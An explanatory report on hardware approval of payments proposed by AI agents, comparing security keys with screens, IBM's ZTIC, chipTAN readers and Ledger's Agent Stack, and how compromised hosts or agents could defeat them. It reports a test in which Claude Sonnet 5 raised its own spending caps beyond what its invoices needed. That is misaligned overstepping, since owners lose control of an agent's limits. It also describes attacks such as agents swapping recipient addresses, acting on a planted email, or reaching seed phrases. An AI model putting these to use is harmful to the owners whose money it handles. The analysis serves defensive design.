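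The browser was the weak point because it carries the text from the service to the key, and a browser that does not support the extension leaves the text out. In December 2018, Lundberg (2018), a participant in the WebAuthn work, passed on a reminder that most browsers did not support the extensions yet. They never added support, and in April 2020 Bradley (2020) merged a change titled "remove unimplemented extensions". The second version of WebAuthn appeared without the extensions.

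The following month, people from Google, Microsoft, Stripe and Yubico discussed new proposals for transaction confirmation, according to the minutes of W3C's *Joint Task Force WebAuthn/WPWG* (2020). In March 2021 Rusnak (2021), a co-founder of the company behind the Trezor hardware wallets, called the removal "a great shame". He wrote that FIDO2 devices with a display already existed and attached a photograph of one. He also liked the suggestion of sending structured data instead of free text. The key could then control how the amount and recipient are displayed, which makes it harder to mislead the user with a cleverly worded prompt.

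Lundberg (2021) replied that the extensions needed support from browsers as well as device makers. Representatives of the major browsers had said they had no plans to implement them, and the working group wanted the standard to reflect what people could use. The objection was practical, and nobody in the exchange argued that showing the transaction on the key was a bad idea. There was probably also a vicious circle, in which browser makers had little reason to support screens because few keys had them, and key makers had little reason to add screens without browser support.

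Rolf Lindemann, who had worked on the earlier extensions, tried again with an *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*. His proposal allowed either the key or the browser to show the text, and recorded which one did. Text shown by the key became part of the data that the key added and signed, while text shown only by the browser appeared only in the browser's record. A service could then have told whether the firm saw a payment on a trusted screen or on the host. Lindemann (2024) thought he could reuse the old extension's name without causing trouble, because browsers had never supported the extension in practice. The working group closed the proposal in April 2025 without adopting it.

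W3C has since recommended a third version of WebAuthn, as PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* reports. Yubico has proposed its signing extension for the fourth version. If W3C accepts it, browsers will have a standard way to request a key's signature on a payment order, but still no standard way to display the order on the key.

### A security key with a screen and keypad

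Wultra, a Czech company, did not wait for the browsers. Its Talisman is a FIDO2 key with a small display, physical buttons, a keypad and a secure element. Breckenridge and colleagues describe how it approves an action:

1. The service puts the action and a nonce into the WebAuthn challenge, in a form that the device can read.
2. The Talisman shows the action on its own display.
3. The user checks it and enters a PIN on the device's keypad.
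4. The Talisman signs the challenge, which includes the fields that it displayed.

If the host swaps the supplier's address for the stranger's, the Talisman displays the stranger's address. The host cannot record the PIN, because nobody types it on the host. Disguising the payment as a login also fails if the bookkeeper reads the display before entering the PIN. The service does not need the extensions that W3C removed, because the action travels in a field that every browser already handles. However, the device needs the action in readable form, and an ordinary key gets only a hash, so the service and the device have to be designed for each other.

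Banks are the main customers. European banks have a legal reason to want such a device, because payment rules there require dynamic linking, meaning that the authentication code must depend on the amount and the payee. According to launch material in Roklen24's *Wultra Introduces Talisman, a Personal Identity Device*, Wultra had delivered nearly 10,000 devices to pilot banks and had orders for tens of thousands more. Wultra also claims that the Talisman costs a half to a third as much as less secure competitors. OneSpan's *Digipass Fido Touch Datasheet* describes a similar product, a FIDO2 device with a color screen that can also sign transactions.

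In their October 2026 classification, Breckenridge and colleagues find that a security key without a screen cannot prove that a human approved a specific action. They find that the Talisman can, as can Ledger's hardware wallets if they run an app written for the purpose.

The firm's payment service would have to support the Talisman before the firm could use it for USDC. The screen might also be too small to show a full Ethereum address. The Paypers' *Wultra launches Talisman personal identity device* mentions a two-line display, which is enough for an amount and a bank account number. An Ethereum address has 42 characters, and if the device shows only the first and last few, an attacker can generate a different address that matches those characters.

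## Bank readers that show payee and amount

Banks gave customers devices with displays long before the Talisman, because criminals had begun to change transfers on customers' own computers. German banks had relied on printed lists of one-time transaction numbers, or TANs. When phishing sites started collecting these, the banks numbered the lists and asked for a specific entry, such as number 23, which was valid only for the transfer the customer had just submitted.

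Malware got around this too, as the German security company RedTeam Pentesting describes in *Man-in-the-Middle-Angriffe auf das chipTAN comfort-Verfahren im Online-Banking* (2009). A program on the customer's computer replaces the transfer on its way to the bank, then passes the bank's request for number 23 back to the customer. The customer sees their own transfer on the screen and types the number. The number is bound to one transfer, as intended, but that transfer is the attacker's. RedTeam demonstrated the attack in 2005, and criminals were using it by 2008 at the latest.

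Stronger logins could not stop malware that waited until the customer had logged in. According to Electronic Payments International, the security firm Symantec had detected one such program, Silentbanker, in December 2007 and was among those warning that two-factor login was useless on an infected computer.

Suppose the firm in the example pays its supplier by bank transfer, with €500 in place of 500 USDC and account numbers in place of the two addresses.

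### IBM's display between the browser and the bank

IBM's research laboratory in Zurich built a device for this situation, which Weigold, Kramp and colleagues (2008), in *The Zurich Trusted Information Channel*, presented as a defense against both malware and interception on the network. The Zurich (later "Zone") Trusted Information Channel, or ZTIC, is a USB stick with a small display and at least two buttons, OK and Cancel. A description by Baentsch, Buhler and colleagues, from the same team, and a summary on jmason.ie's *IBM's ZTIC* (2008) together give the sequence:

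1. The user plugs in the ZTIC. The computer treats it as a memory stick, so it needs no driver, and runs a small relay program that connects only to bank websites configured in advance.
2. The user opens the bank's website in an ordinary browser. The relay program sends the traffic through the ZTIC, which sets up its own encrypted connection to the bank using TLS, the standard behind secure websites.
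3. The ZTIC scans the traffic for sensitive operations, such as transfers, and lets everything else pass.
4. When it finds a transfer, it holds it back and shows the important details on its display.
5. If the user presses OK, the transfer goes to the bank. If they press Cancel, it doesn't.

If malware changes the account number in the browser, the ZTIC shows the changed number. After the user presses OK, the computer only relays encrypted data that it can't read or alter. The user therefore sees the same transfer that the bank will receive. The bank doesn't have to change its server.

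The design relies on the ZTIC recognizing every request that matters, because any request it classifies as harmless goes through without the user's approval. This is manageable for a bank's website, which has only a few ways to move money. Malware that has stolen a password could presumably also bypass the stick and connect to the bank directly, unless the bank requires a key that only the stick holds. The ZTIC can store such a key, optionally on a smartcard.

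Price was the other obstacle. The Swiss bank UBS sold the ZTIC to customers for €50, according to *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016). Readers built to an earlier European standard, FINREAD, cost over €200, and hardly any bank adopted them. Alhanahnah and Chadwick estimate that even the theft of €36 million from European accounts in 2012 came to about €1 per online banking customer, so a bank had little financial reason to pay for an expensive display.

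### A chipTAN transfer from screen to number

German banks settled on something cheaper. A chipTAN reader is about the size of a pocket calculator, with a display, a keypad, a slot for the customer's bank card and five light sensors on the back. The card does the cryptography, which keeps the reader simple, and a comparable model cost about €15. It has no cable to the computer. The firm's transfer would go like this:

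1. The agent fills in the transfer on the bank's website, with €500 and the stranger's account number.
2. The bank generates a "flicker code" from the data it received. On the web page this appears as five bars that switch between black and white, and it encodes the amount and the account number.
3. The bookkeeper inserts the firm's bank card into the reader and holds the reader against the screen, where the sensors pick up the code.
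4. The reader displays the account number and the amount, and the bookkeeper confirms each of them.
5. The card calculates a TAN from these details, and the reader displays it.
6. The bookkeeper types the TAN into the website. The bank checks that it matches the transfer and carries the transfer out.

This closely resembles the small display device in Basin and colleagues' theory. The host receives the TAN when the bookkeeper types it, but can't use it for anything else. Showing a forged flicker code with the supplier's account wouldn't help the host either, because the resulting TAN would not match the transfer to the stranger.

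With an earlier kind of reader, customers typed the account number and amount on the keypad themselves. The manufacturer Reiner SCT advertised the flicker code as a way to avoid entering everything twice, but Alhanahnah and Chadwick argue that typing was safer. If the bookkeeper copies the supplier's account number from the contract into the reader, the card computes a TAN for the supplier. The bank then rejects the transfer to the stranger even if nobody notices anything wrong, whereas with the flicker code somebody has to notice. But typing doesn't help if the bookkeeper copies the number from the agent's payment page.

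### A total instead of the payees

In 2009 the company RedTeam examined chipTAN, found three ways around it, and automated all three in test code. The attacks exploit details the reader doesn't show, without tampering with the reader itself.

The simplest attack targets collective transfers, in which a customer approves several payments with one TAN. The reader showed only the total and the number of payments, so malware could replace every payee's account with the attacker's without changing the amounts. If a firm paid ten suppliers a total of €5,000, the reader would show €5,000 and 10 whoever received the money, so even a careful bookkeeper could not detect the change from it.

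A customer who never makes collective transfers was also at risk. When the bookkeeper enters a single payment of €500, the malware creates a collective transfer in the background that contains one payment, €500 to the attacker, and shows the flicker code for that transfer. The reader displays the amount and the number of transfers, which is 1. The malware also rewrites the instructions on the web page to ask the bookkeeper to check those two values, and both match. The bookkeeper might remember that the reader used to show an account number, but there is little to remind them because the reader shows everything the page tells them to check.

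The third attack used IBANs, international account numbers of up to 34 characters. The reader showed only the third, fourth and last four characters. Malware can't change which characters appear, but it can change the instructions so that the customer compares these six with other positions in the supplier's IBAN where the same characters occur. RedTeam thought a long IBAN would very likely contain them somewhere.

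The attacker could not change the amount in any of the three attacks, so RedTeam still considered chipTAN better than numbered lists. The company recommended telling customers exactly what the reader should show for each kind of transfer, which would expose the second and third attacks. Protecting collective transfers would require a fuller display.

Even a complete and truthful display doesn't help if the customer misunderstands what it is for. Schneier on Security's *Man-in-the-Middle Bank Fraud Attack* (2012) described malware called Tatanga, which picked the account it could take the most from, started a transfer and told the customer that the bank was running a chipTAN "test". The customer, believing this, generated a real TAN. The fake German instructions, reproduced in Vigilance Security Magazine, even advised comparing the reader's display with an original document such as an invoice.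 Tatanga then altered the displayed balance and transaction history to hide the theft.

### Dynamic linking in European law

European law requires banks and other payment providers to connect the approval to the payment. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this dynamic linking. When a provider has to authenticate a customer for a remote electronic payment, it must ensure four things:

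1. The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
3. The code that the provider accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The provider must also protect the authenticity and integrity of the information displayed to the payer at every stage. A prompt drawn by a compromised host is unlikely to meet this requirement. But the regulation allows multi-purpose devices such as phones instead of a separate reader if the provider takes measures against compromise, including separate secure environments for the software.

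For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the specified payees. This appears to rule out a TAN that depends only on the total and the number of transfers. But tying the code to the payees would not have been enough to stop the attack on collective transfers. The malware changed the payees before the bank generated the flicker code, so the code would have been tied to the attacker's accounts. The customer also needs to see the payees on a screen that the malware can't alter.

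Providers may skip authentication for some payments, including those of up to €30, within limits on their number or total, and later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. The firm's €500 payment is too large for the low-value exemption, but the bank could skip authentication if the payee is on the firm's list of trusted beneficiaries. Changing that list requires strong authentication, but Article 5 applies to payments and, as worded, does not require the code for a list change to be specific to the new payee. Unless the bank shows the account number anyway, an agent could get the stranger onto the list by asking the bookkeeper to approve "an update to the payee list".

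The EU plans to replace the current framework with a Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament's economic committee approved the package at second reading by large majorities, and a plenary vote is provisionally set for December 14, 2026. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029. It moves some requirements from secondary rules and official guidance into the main legislation, as the lawyer Scott McInnes explained in *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR*, an interview with Ifrim (2026).

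Neither The Paypers' account nor the overview in The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) lists a measure aimed at payments that an AI agent initiates, so general rules on authentication and consent will presumably have to cover them. How they would do so is unsettled. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, which discusses the similar British rules, raises the question of whether the bank authenticates the customer or the authority delegated to the agent. According to the article, a customer might authenticate once when setting up the agent, or list trusted beneficiaries, but whether such arrangements comply will depend on their substance.

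Two of the new measures could matter to the example. The regulation extends a check that compares the payee's name with the account number, which euro-area providers have had to offer for euro transfers since October 2025. If the agent enters the supplier's name with the stranger's account, the bank should report a mismatch. A plain USDC transfer has no such check. However, malware could hide a warning that appears only on the host. The regulation also requires providers to refund consumers whom a fraudster deceived by impersonating the provider. This might cover a trick like the fake chipTAN test, but a firm could not rely on it because it is not a consumer.

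### Whether people notice a changed account number

All of this assumes that the customer compares the numbers. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues tested that assumption with 92 participants in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008). In the scheme they tested, which many banks used at the time, the bank texts the customer the transfer details and a code, and the customer is supposed to check the details before copying the code to the website.

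The researchers altered the account number in some of the transfers. The attacks succeeded 21% of the time when they changed half of the digits and 61% of the time when they changed only one digit out of eight. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (2010), a later paper by three of the researchers, Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, reports these figures. It adds that longer IBANs would be harder to compare, and that repeating the comparison for every transfer could make people apathetic, which is again the problem of approval fatigue. It also objects to banks holding customers responsible for every transfer confirmed with a code if many customers can't perform the check.

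The 61% is close to a worst case for bank transfers, because a thief would need an account number that differs from the supplier's by a single digit. The 21% is probably a better guide to ordinary fraud. Neither figure applies directly to a reader, because a reader asks the customer to confirm each detail, whereas a text message puts the code next to the details and lets the customer skip to it. An Ethereum address is harder to check than the numbers in the experiment because it is five times as long.

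Alhanahnah and Chadwick ran a newer experiment with a simulated USB device that displayed each transfer and had buttons to accept or decline it. Ten master's students entered five transfers from a sheet of paper, and the test server changed one digit of one account number. Seven of the ten missed the change. When the device also read the details aloud, four missed it. All ten used the silent version first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

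They then repeated the test online with paid participants, each of whom used only one version. People spotted the change in 12% of cases with the silent device and 33% with speech, even though the server changed several digits for some participants. Both rates are low, but Alhanahnah and Chadwick could use only 413 of the 2,249 submissions, and they suspect that many of the remaining participants clicked "accept" without looking in order to get paid. The comparison between the two versions is more informative than the rates. It suggests that speech helps, but that most people in a hurry still won't notice the change.

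Qin and Duan's participants needed some understanding of what a wallet request does to judge it. Even when people only have to compare two numbers, they make mistakes often enough that a careful design should not depend on that comparison alone.

Alzomai and colleagues proposed having software make the comparison. The customer photographs the transfer on the computer screen with a phone, which reads the text and compares it with the bank's message. In their tests, the phone read the text correctly in 49 of 60 attempts. This method would catch malware that shows the customer one account and sends the bank another, but not an agent that picked the wrong account, because the screen and the message would both contain that account's number.

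### Why two fields are easier to check than an agent's action

Bank transfers are among the easiest approvals to check. Nearly all of the risk to the customer's money comes from a wrong payee or a wrong amount, so the reader needs to show only those two fields, and the manufacturer knows in advance how to label them. A bookkeeper can look up both values beforehand and treat any difference as an error, without having to judge whether the transfer is a good idea.

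An arbitrary agent action has none of these advantages. If an agent is about to run a script on the firm's customer database, the bookkeeper can't tell from two fields whether that is safe. Somebody has to choose what the device displays, and they may leave out the harmful line, just as the payees were left out for a collective transfer. The bookkeeper would also have to understand the script, because there is nothing to compare it with.

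An allowance on the Ethereum blockchain permits later withdrawals, but it has an address and an amount just as a transfer does. A reader that shows only those two fields would display both in the same way, so the device also needs to show the type of action being approved. Customers lacked this information when malware passed off a single transfer as a collective one. More complex transactions need considerably more than a third field to be readable.

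A firm can avoid some of this difficulty by restricting what its agent may request. If the agent can only fill in a payee and an amount, and the payment service rejects everything else, a cheap reader is enough.

### The five questions for a €500 transfer

With chipTAN, the firm's bank card holds the key, so the agent can fill in transfers but can't calculate a TAN for any of them. The ZTIC stick holds the keys that protect its connection.

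The reader draws its own screen, and the host can't alter what appears there. But the host controls the web page next to it, including the instructions for using the reader. Both the disguised collective transfer and the fake test relied on that control. The bookkeeper is safer with a printed card that says "the reader must always show the supplier's account number" than with any instructions on the computer.

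For a single transfer, the TAN covers the amount and the payee. Nobody can supply it without the card and a reader, and software can't insert the card or press the reader's keys. Software can't press the ZTIC's buttons either, even though the stick is plugged into the host.

A TAN gives an outside auditor weaker evidence than a blockchain signature does. Because a TAN has to be short enough to type, it can't be a signature that anyone with a public key can check. The bank has to verify it with its own secret information, so the auditor has to trust the bank's records. If the firm disputes the transfer to the stranger, those records can show that the TAN matched the stranger's account. A reader working as designed would therefore have displayed that account number, or at least six characters of it.

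## Ledger Agent Stack and approval on a hardware wallet

A hardware wallet holds the key used to move the money, whereas a chipTAN reader produces a code and the bank then moves the money. The wallet also runs small apps that can decode many kinds of transaction. Ledger, a company based in Paris, has by its own count sold more than 8 million of these devices, which it calls signers. In 2026 it began to market them, under the slogan that agents propose, humans sign and hardware enforces, as the place for people to approve actions proposed by AI agents.

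Suppose the firm keeps its USDC in an Ethereum account whose key is stored on a Ledger. The agent runs on the bookkeeper's computer, and the Ledger is plugged into the same computer.

### The chips behind the screen

Breckenridge and colleagues describe the inside of three Ledger models. Each has a microcontroller, an ordinary small processor, and a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that runs the firmware and the apps the owner installs. The Ethereum app therefore decodes the payment on the secure element rather than on the host. The firmware displays and signs only what an installed app instructs it to.

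Ledger's models differ in how text from the secure element reaches the screen. On the Nano X, the microcontroller drives the screen and registers button presses, and the secure element checks the microcontroller's firmware every time the device starts. On the Stax and the Flex, the secure element controls the touchscreen directly.

Breckenridge and colleagues count all three screens as trusted, because the host can neither draw on them nor read them. The Stax and Flex still look safer, because the secure element controls their screens directly. If someone took over the Nano X's microcontroller while it was running, they could put the supplier's address on the screen, and the firmware check would not run again until the next start. The secure element's direct control is also why a touchscreen can count as a trusted input here, even though software can simulate taps on a phone.

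The owner can check that a device is genuine by running a command that queries Ledger's attestation service. The result appears on the host, so a compromised host can show that the device passed even if it failed. The check may also miss hardware added to a genuine device. The Paypers' *Ledger launches Atom secure phone after wallet tampering* (2026) describes a case of such tampering.

### From the request to the blockchain

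Ledger's main tool for agents is the Ledger Wallet CLI, a program that a person or an agent operates by typing commands. With the sequence that Ledger documents for it, the payment would go like this:

1. The bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the supplier 500 USDC. These words never reach the Ledger, so the device cannot compare the payment with them.
2. The agent finds an address and runs the "send" command with the firm's account, the recipient and the amount. A compromised agent can choose all three. On Ethereum it can also attach data of its own, and so call a contract function that has nothing to do with the invoice.
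3. The CLI builds the unsigned transaction, prints the recipient, amount and fee in the terminal, and passes the data to the device over USB. All of this happens on the host. An agent that controls the host can replace the CLI with a program that prints the supplier's address and sends the stranger's.
4. The Ethereum app on the secure element decodes the data. It finds the transfer function, the recipient and the number 500,000,000, which it can show as 500 USDC if it has reliable information about the token. The agent can't change how the app reads the data, but it can pick a transaction that the app is unable to decode.
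5. The device shows the payment, including the stranger's address. The agent can't touch this screen, but it can still influence the person looking at it, for instance by claiming that the supplier has a new wallet or by editing the invoice.
6. The bookkeeper approves or rejects the payment on the device. Software on the host can do neither, although it can send the same request again after a rejection.
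7. The secure element signs. From here on, any change to the recipient, the amount or the sequence number makes the signature invalid.
8. The CLI broadcasts the signed transaction to the network and prints its identifier. A compromised host can hold the transaction back, or report a failure and ask for the payment again. If the second request uses the next sequence number, both payments are valid and the host can broadcast both.

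The double payment in the last step would be hard to spot on the device, because each request shows the right supplier and the right amount. The bookkeeper would have to look up the first payment on the blockchain, preferably from another computer, before approving a second one.

The fifth step improves on a bank reader that shows only two fields. According to Ledger's guide for app developers, *Signing transactions and messages*, the first page should state whether the request is a transaction or a message, the network, and the type of operation, such as a send, swap or approval. An allowance that lets the stranger withdraw 500 USDC later should therefore look different from a payment of 500 USDC.

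Ledger's setup also makes the host slightly more exposed. Ledger's *wallet-cli-usage*, the instruction text (or "skill") for operating the CLI, requires the agent to switch off its sandbox for every command that opens the device. A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach, and it normally blocks USB. If an attacker has tampered with the CLI, the malicious version runs without those limits. It still can't extract the key from the Ledger, but it may be able to read the firm's files.

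The same skill instructs the agent to ask for the recipient when it is missing, because a wrong guess can lose money permanently. This may stop the agent from inventing an address in some cases, but it won't help if the agent has already found an address in the wrong invoice.

### From a hackathon entry to Agent Intent

An approval queue for agents appeared in February 2026 in *Agent Payments with Ledger*, an entry in a USDC hackathon. An agent submitted a payment with an amount, a recipient and a memo, and a person reviewed it on a web page and signed it on a Ledger device. The project was not an official product. Its credits name Ledger executive Ian Rogers, two people called Philippe and Guillaume, and the AI model Claude.

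In March the payments company MoonPay (2026) added Ledger support to MoonPay Agents, its command-line wallet for AI agents. It used the Device Management Kit, Ledger's software library for connecting applications to its devices. The agent can prepare transfers, swaps and moves between blockchains, but the user has to approve each one on a Ledger connected by USB. The software switches between the Ledger's apps automatically, so one task can involve several blockchains.

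As the 500 USDC example shows, the agent can still hallucinate an address, and the funds are then safe only if the user notices. MoonPay's announcement was therefore wrong to claim that there is "no risk the agent will hallucinate and misuse the funds". Ledger's legal notice for its own CLI more accurately warns that instructions from AI agents may contain errors and that users must verify all details on the device's screen.

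In April, Rogers laid out the rest of the plan in Ledger's *Securing Your Agents With A Hardware Root of Trust* (2026). Agent Identity, the CLI and the skills were due in the second quarter, Agent Intents and Agent Policies in the third, and Proof of Human in the fourth.

Ledger launched Agent Stack on July 16. SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026) lists its parts, all of them open source:

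- The Ledger Wallet CLI and two similar tools for institutions.
- Skills that teach a coding agent to build Ledger approval into other software with the Device Management Kit.
- An app that uses the Ledger to encrypt an agent's passwords and other secrets.
- An app that turns the Ledger into a security key for logins.

An agent can read balances without the device, but anything that moves money requires an approval on it.

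In October, Ledger (2026) announced Agent Intent, a product version of the queue, together with the Atom, a phone-like device planned for summer 2027. Ledger said Agent Intent already worked with compatible signers.

Ledger has shipped the CLI, the skills and the queue, although the queue arrived about two weeks after its target quarter ended. In late November, Ledger's overview of its agent tools had no entry for Agent Policies, Agent Identity or Proof of Human. Agent Intent gives each agent a software identity, but Ledger had promised in its roadmap an identity anchored in Ledger hardware and registered on a blockchain. Proof of Human, which is meant to show that a real and unique person is behind an agent, was not yet late, because its target was the fourth quarter, which had a month left.

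### Local agents, remote agents and the queue

The CLI suits a local agent, which works on the bookkeeper's computer while the bookkeeper is there to answer. A remote agent runs on a server, perhaps overnight, with no Ledger plugged in and nobody to press it. Ledger designed Agent Intent mainly for remote agents:

1. The owner registers the agent and chooses which accounts it may see.
2. The agent puts a proposed action, called an intent, in the owner's queue. It needs no device for this, and its commands cannot broadcast a transaction.
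3. The owner opens the queue when it suits them, reviews each action on the Ledger, and approves or rejects it.
4. The agent can check what became of its proposals, or cancel them.

Local agents can also use the queue, but Ledger notes that they lose most of the benefit because they propose transactions only while a session is open.

The remote arrangement has a security advantage that Ledger's descriptions hardly mention. The bookkeeper can read the queue and connect the Ledger on a computer that doesn't run the agent. An attacker who takes over the agent's server can queue a payment to the stranger but can't alter the supplier's contract on the bookkeeper's computer. Comparing the two addresses is therefore a much stronger check than it is with a local agent.

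*Agent Payments with Ledger* describes one way to register an agent. The owner creates a key pair for the agent and approves it on the Ledger. The agent receives a file containing its key and signs every request with it, and the server rejects requests whose timestamp is more than five minutes off. The owner can revoke the key at any time. The key lets the agent propose payments but not make them, so someone who steals the file can only fill the queue with bad requests.

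A record of which agent proposed a payment can mislead because it doesn't show who instructed the agent, as Rogers points out in Ledger's *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026). If an attacker's email caused the firm's agent to propose the payment to the stranger, the log will still correctly name the firm's agent. Rogers calls agent identity without a check at the moment of the transaction "worse than useless", because it makes a bad record look official.

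A queue also delays the decision, which matters much more for a trade than for an invoice. In Ledger's example of a currency swap, the price quote is valid for 30 seconds. If the agent drafts a swap on Friday and the owner looks at it on Monday, the software has to fetch a new price, and the owner has to check it on the device.

Delay may help the bookkeeper pay attention. They can set aside ten minutes to go through the queue with the contracts at hand, whereas a local agent interrupts whatever they are doing. But a queue of 30 similar payments could just as easily lead them to click through approvals, as Anthropic saw its testers do.

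### Swaps, logins and plane tickets

Ledger wants users to approve more than transfers on the device. Each new kind of action needs an app on the secure element that can decode it and determine what to display. For most swap providers, a separate Exchange app on the device shows the amounts and the provider. Swaps through decentralized exchanges instead use the app for the relevant blockchain. How clearly that app can display a contract call depends largely on clear-signing descriptors, files that specify how to present the call.

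One of Ledger's examples for Agent Intent is a flight booking that doesn't involve cryptocurrency. A user asks for the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon under $300, the agent drafts a card payment through a Mastercard system, and the user confirms "the exact charge" on the Ledger device before the agent books anything.

The device can easily display the charge, but if the agent has picked the wrong date, the owner may see a correct charge for a useless ticket. To catch this, the device would need to show the date, the route and the passenger's name, and the airline would have to honor only a booking with those details. The example is probably more a plan than a working feature. Tessl's *agent-skills*, in a registry of agent skills, reproduces Ledger's description of the Agent Intent commands, which covers payments on Ethereum and Solana and swaps on Ethereum, but no card payments.

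Like a YubiKey, a Ledger used for logins approves access, not individual actions. Ledger's *Security Key* explains that an agent can't start a new session with a protected service by itself, but can work in a session the owner has already opened. Once the bookkeeper has logged in to GitHub, for example, the agent can delete a project there without another touch. Ledger nevertheless presents login approval as a simple way to keep a human in the loop.

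The CLI's encrypted storage for secrets has a similar limit. The owner needs the Ledger device to set it up, but afterward a password and a network connection are enough to decrypt a file. Ledger tells owners never to let an agent handle that password, and admits that another program running under the same user account may be able to read it.

### Approving a limit once

The February prototype supported x402, a protocol in which a web service replies to a request with a price. The agent puts the price in the queue, the owner signs an authorization on the Ledger, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached. The authorization specifies the payment and expires after a set time, so a compromised agent can only use it for that payment or leave it unused. This is secure, but some agents make too many payments for anyone to approve each one, for example when they pay one cent per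 database query.

With Ledger's planned Agent Policies, the owner would approve a rule once, such as a maximum of $500 a day or a list of three permitted smart contracts. The agent could then act within that rule without further approval, and anything outside it would go to the owner. In July, The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026) noted that some other wallets already let agents act within rules set by the user, while Ledger's agents could only propose transactions.

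A Ledger signs a payment only after somebody confirms it, so a payment that needs no confirmation must be signed with a different key. In Ledger's plan, that key is in a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that data centers use to store and sign with keys.

Ledger Enterprise, the company's product for institutions, already works this way. People use their Ledgers to set the policy, which can depend on the amount, recipient, asset or time of day, and can require approval from two of three managers or from a particular person. The HSM signs when a request meets the policy. In *Ledger Launches Mobile App for Enterprise Clients*, Spirkovski describes how a manager approves a transaction away from the office. A phone passes the request to a Ledger Stax, which has its own encrypted connection to the HSM, so even a compromised phone can't change what the Stax displays. IBM's ZTIC used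 the computer running the browser as a relay in much the same way.

A smart contract can also enforce a limit. Signet's *The Programmable Economy, Secured* presents a prototype in which the owner uses a Ledger to approve a budget and a time limit. The agent gets its own temporary key, and the contract accepts payments signed with it as long as they stay within the budget.

| | Approving every payment | Limit in an HSM | Limit in a smart contract |
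|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees on the device | The recipient and amount of each payment | The rule, and later only requests that break it | The rule, if the device can display it in readable form |
| What runs unseen | Nothing | Every payment within the rule | Every payment that the contract permits |
| Which key signs the payment | The one in the Ledger | The one in the HSM | The agent's temporary key |
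| Where the limit is enforced | There is none; the person decides each time | In the HSM | On the blockchain |
| 500 USDC to the stranger | Fails if the bookkeeper notices the address | Goes through if the daily limit is $500 | Goes through if the budget allows it |

Ledger's example limit of $500 a day has the same weakness as Circle's caps, because the agent could still send the stranger 15,000 USDC in a 30-day month. A list of permitted recipients would block the first payment, so the choice of rule matters more than the hardware that enforces it.

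The hardware does matter when somebody tries to change the rule. Circle requires only an emailed code to do this. In one test run by Breckenridge and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 had three invoices of 0.01 USDC to pay. It raised the daily cap from 0.01 to 5 USDC and the monthly cap to 50, and mentioned this in its report afterward. If the change had required confirmation on a Ledger, the owner would have seen the new caps first and could have asked why the agent needed so much.

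A rule is harder to judge than a payment, however. The bookkeeper can check a payment address against a contract, but has no document showing what the agent's daily limit should be. A list of three smart contracts may appear as three addresses, and the bookkeeper needs to know what each contract can do to approve the list sensibly.

Where the rule is enforced also affects who can check it. Anyone can read the rule in a smart contract and check the agent's payments against it, although a bug in the contract may let through a payment that the rule forbids. With an HSM, outsiders see only a valid signature and have to rely on the operator's records to learn which rule the HSM applied.

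### Keys that the owner can write down

Most Ledger apps sign with keys derived from a seed, which the owner writes down as a recovery phrase. Cryptocurrency owners almost always need this phrase, because an Ethereum address depends on its key and nobody can issue a replacement key if the device breaks.

But the phrase also lets software sign without the Ledger, so a signature is weaker evidence of approval. An agent could get the phrase even if the owner never gives it to the agent. For example, if the bookkeeper photographed the words, an agent with access to the firm's files could find the picture.

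Breckenridge and colleagues call an approval scheme strong if its evidence holds up even when the owner would like to hand the approvals to an agent, and weak if the evidence holds up only when the owner is honest. They therefore classify a Nano X as at best weak when it signs with a seed-derived key, but say it can be strong when the key can't leave the secure element.

The devices could already support such a key. Each one stores a key that Ledger signed, and the firmware uses it to derive an "endorsement key" for an installed app. Someone could write an app that receives the details of an action, shows them, and signs them with the endorsement key once the owner confirms. A payment service could then verify that this particular app, running on a genuine Ledger, produced the approval. Breckenridge and colleagues stress that the hardware can support this, but Ledger's current apps don't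 do it.

Keeping the firm's money under the endorsement key would be unwise, because losing the device would mean losing the money. The key is better used for a second signature. The payment service could hold the wallet and pay only when it receives an approval signed with the endorsement key. If the Ledger breaks, the firm can register another one without losing any funds.

The difference would matter in a dispute where the payment to the stranger has gone through and the firm says its agent acted alone. If the signature came from a seed-derived key, the firm might be telling the truth, since the agent could have found the seed words. A signature from an endorsement key would mean that somebody confirmed the payment on the device, so the firm could only argue that this person overlooked the address.

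An ordinary Ledger with a seed protects the firm itself well enough, as long as the seed words stay on paper. The stronger key is for banks, auditors and trading partners, who cannot check where the firm keeps those words.

### Outside checks and other makers

Most of what is known about how the agent tools behave comes from Ledger and its partners, who have products to sell. At the launch of Agent Stack, Ledger cited research attributing about 60% of security breaches to human error and finding a vulnerability in about 26% of agent skills. Both figures may be right, but neither measures how well approval on a device stops bad payments. The first arguably counts against Ledger's design, which leaves the final decision to a human.

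Two automated scanners examined the CLI skill on June 15, 2026, and rated it differently. Snyk's *wallet-cli-usage* (2026) rated it a medium risk because it gives an agent direct access to money. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *wallet-cli-usage* (2026) rated it safe but noted that it requires the agent to switch off its sandbox. The difference is of limited interest because an agent needs access to the wallet to prepare a payment. Both scans covered the instructions given to the agent but not the device.

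Breckenridge and colleagues' work is more useful because it is independent and considers the screen, buttons and keys together. But it analyzes the design without trying to break into a Ledger. It also does not establish how often owners notice a wrong address on the screen. The bank experiments with altered account numbers suggest that many would miss a subtle change.

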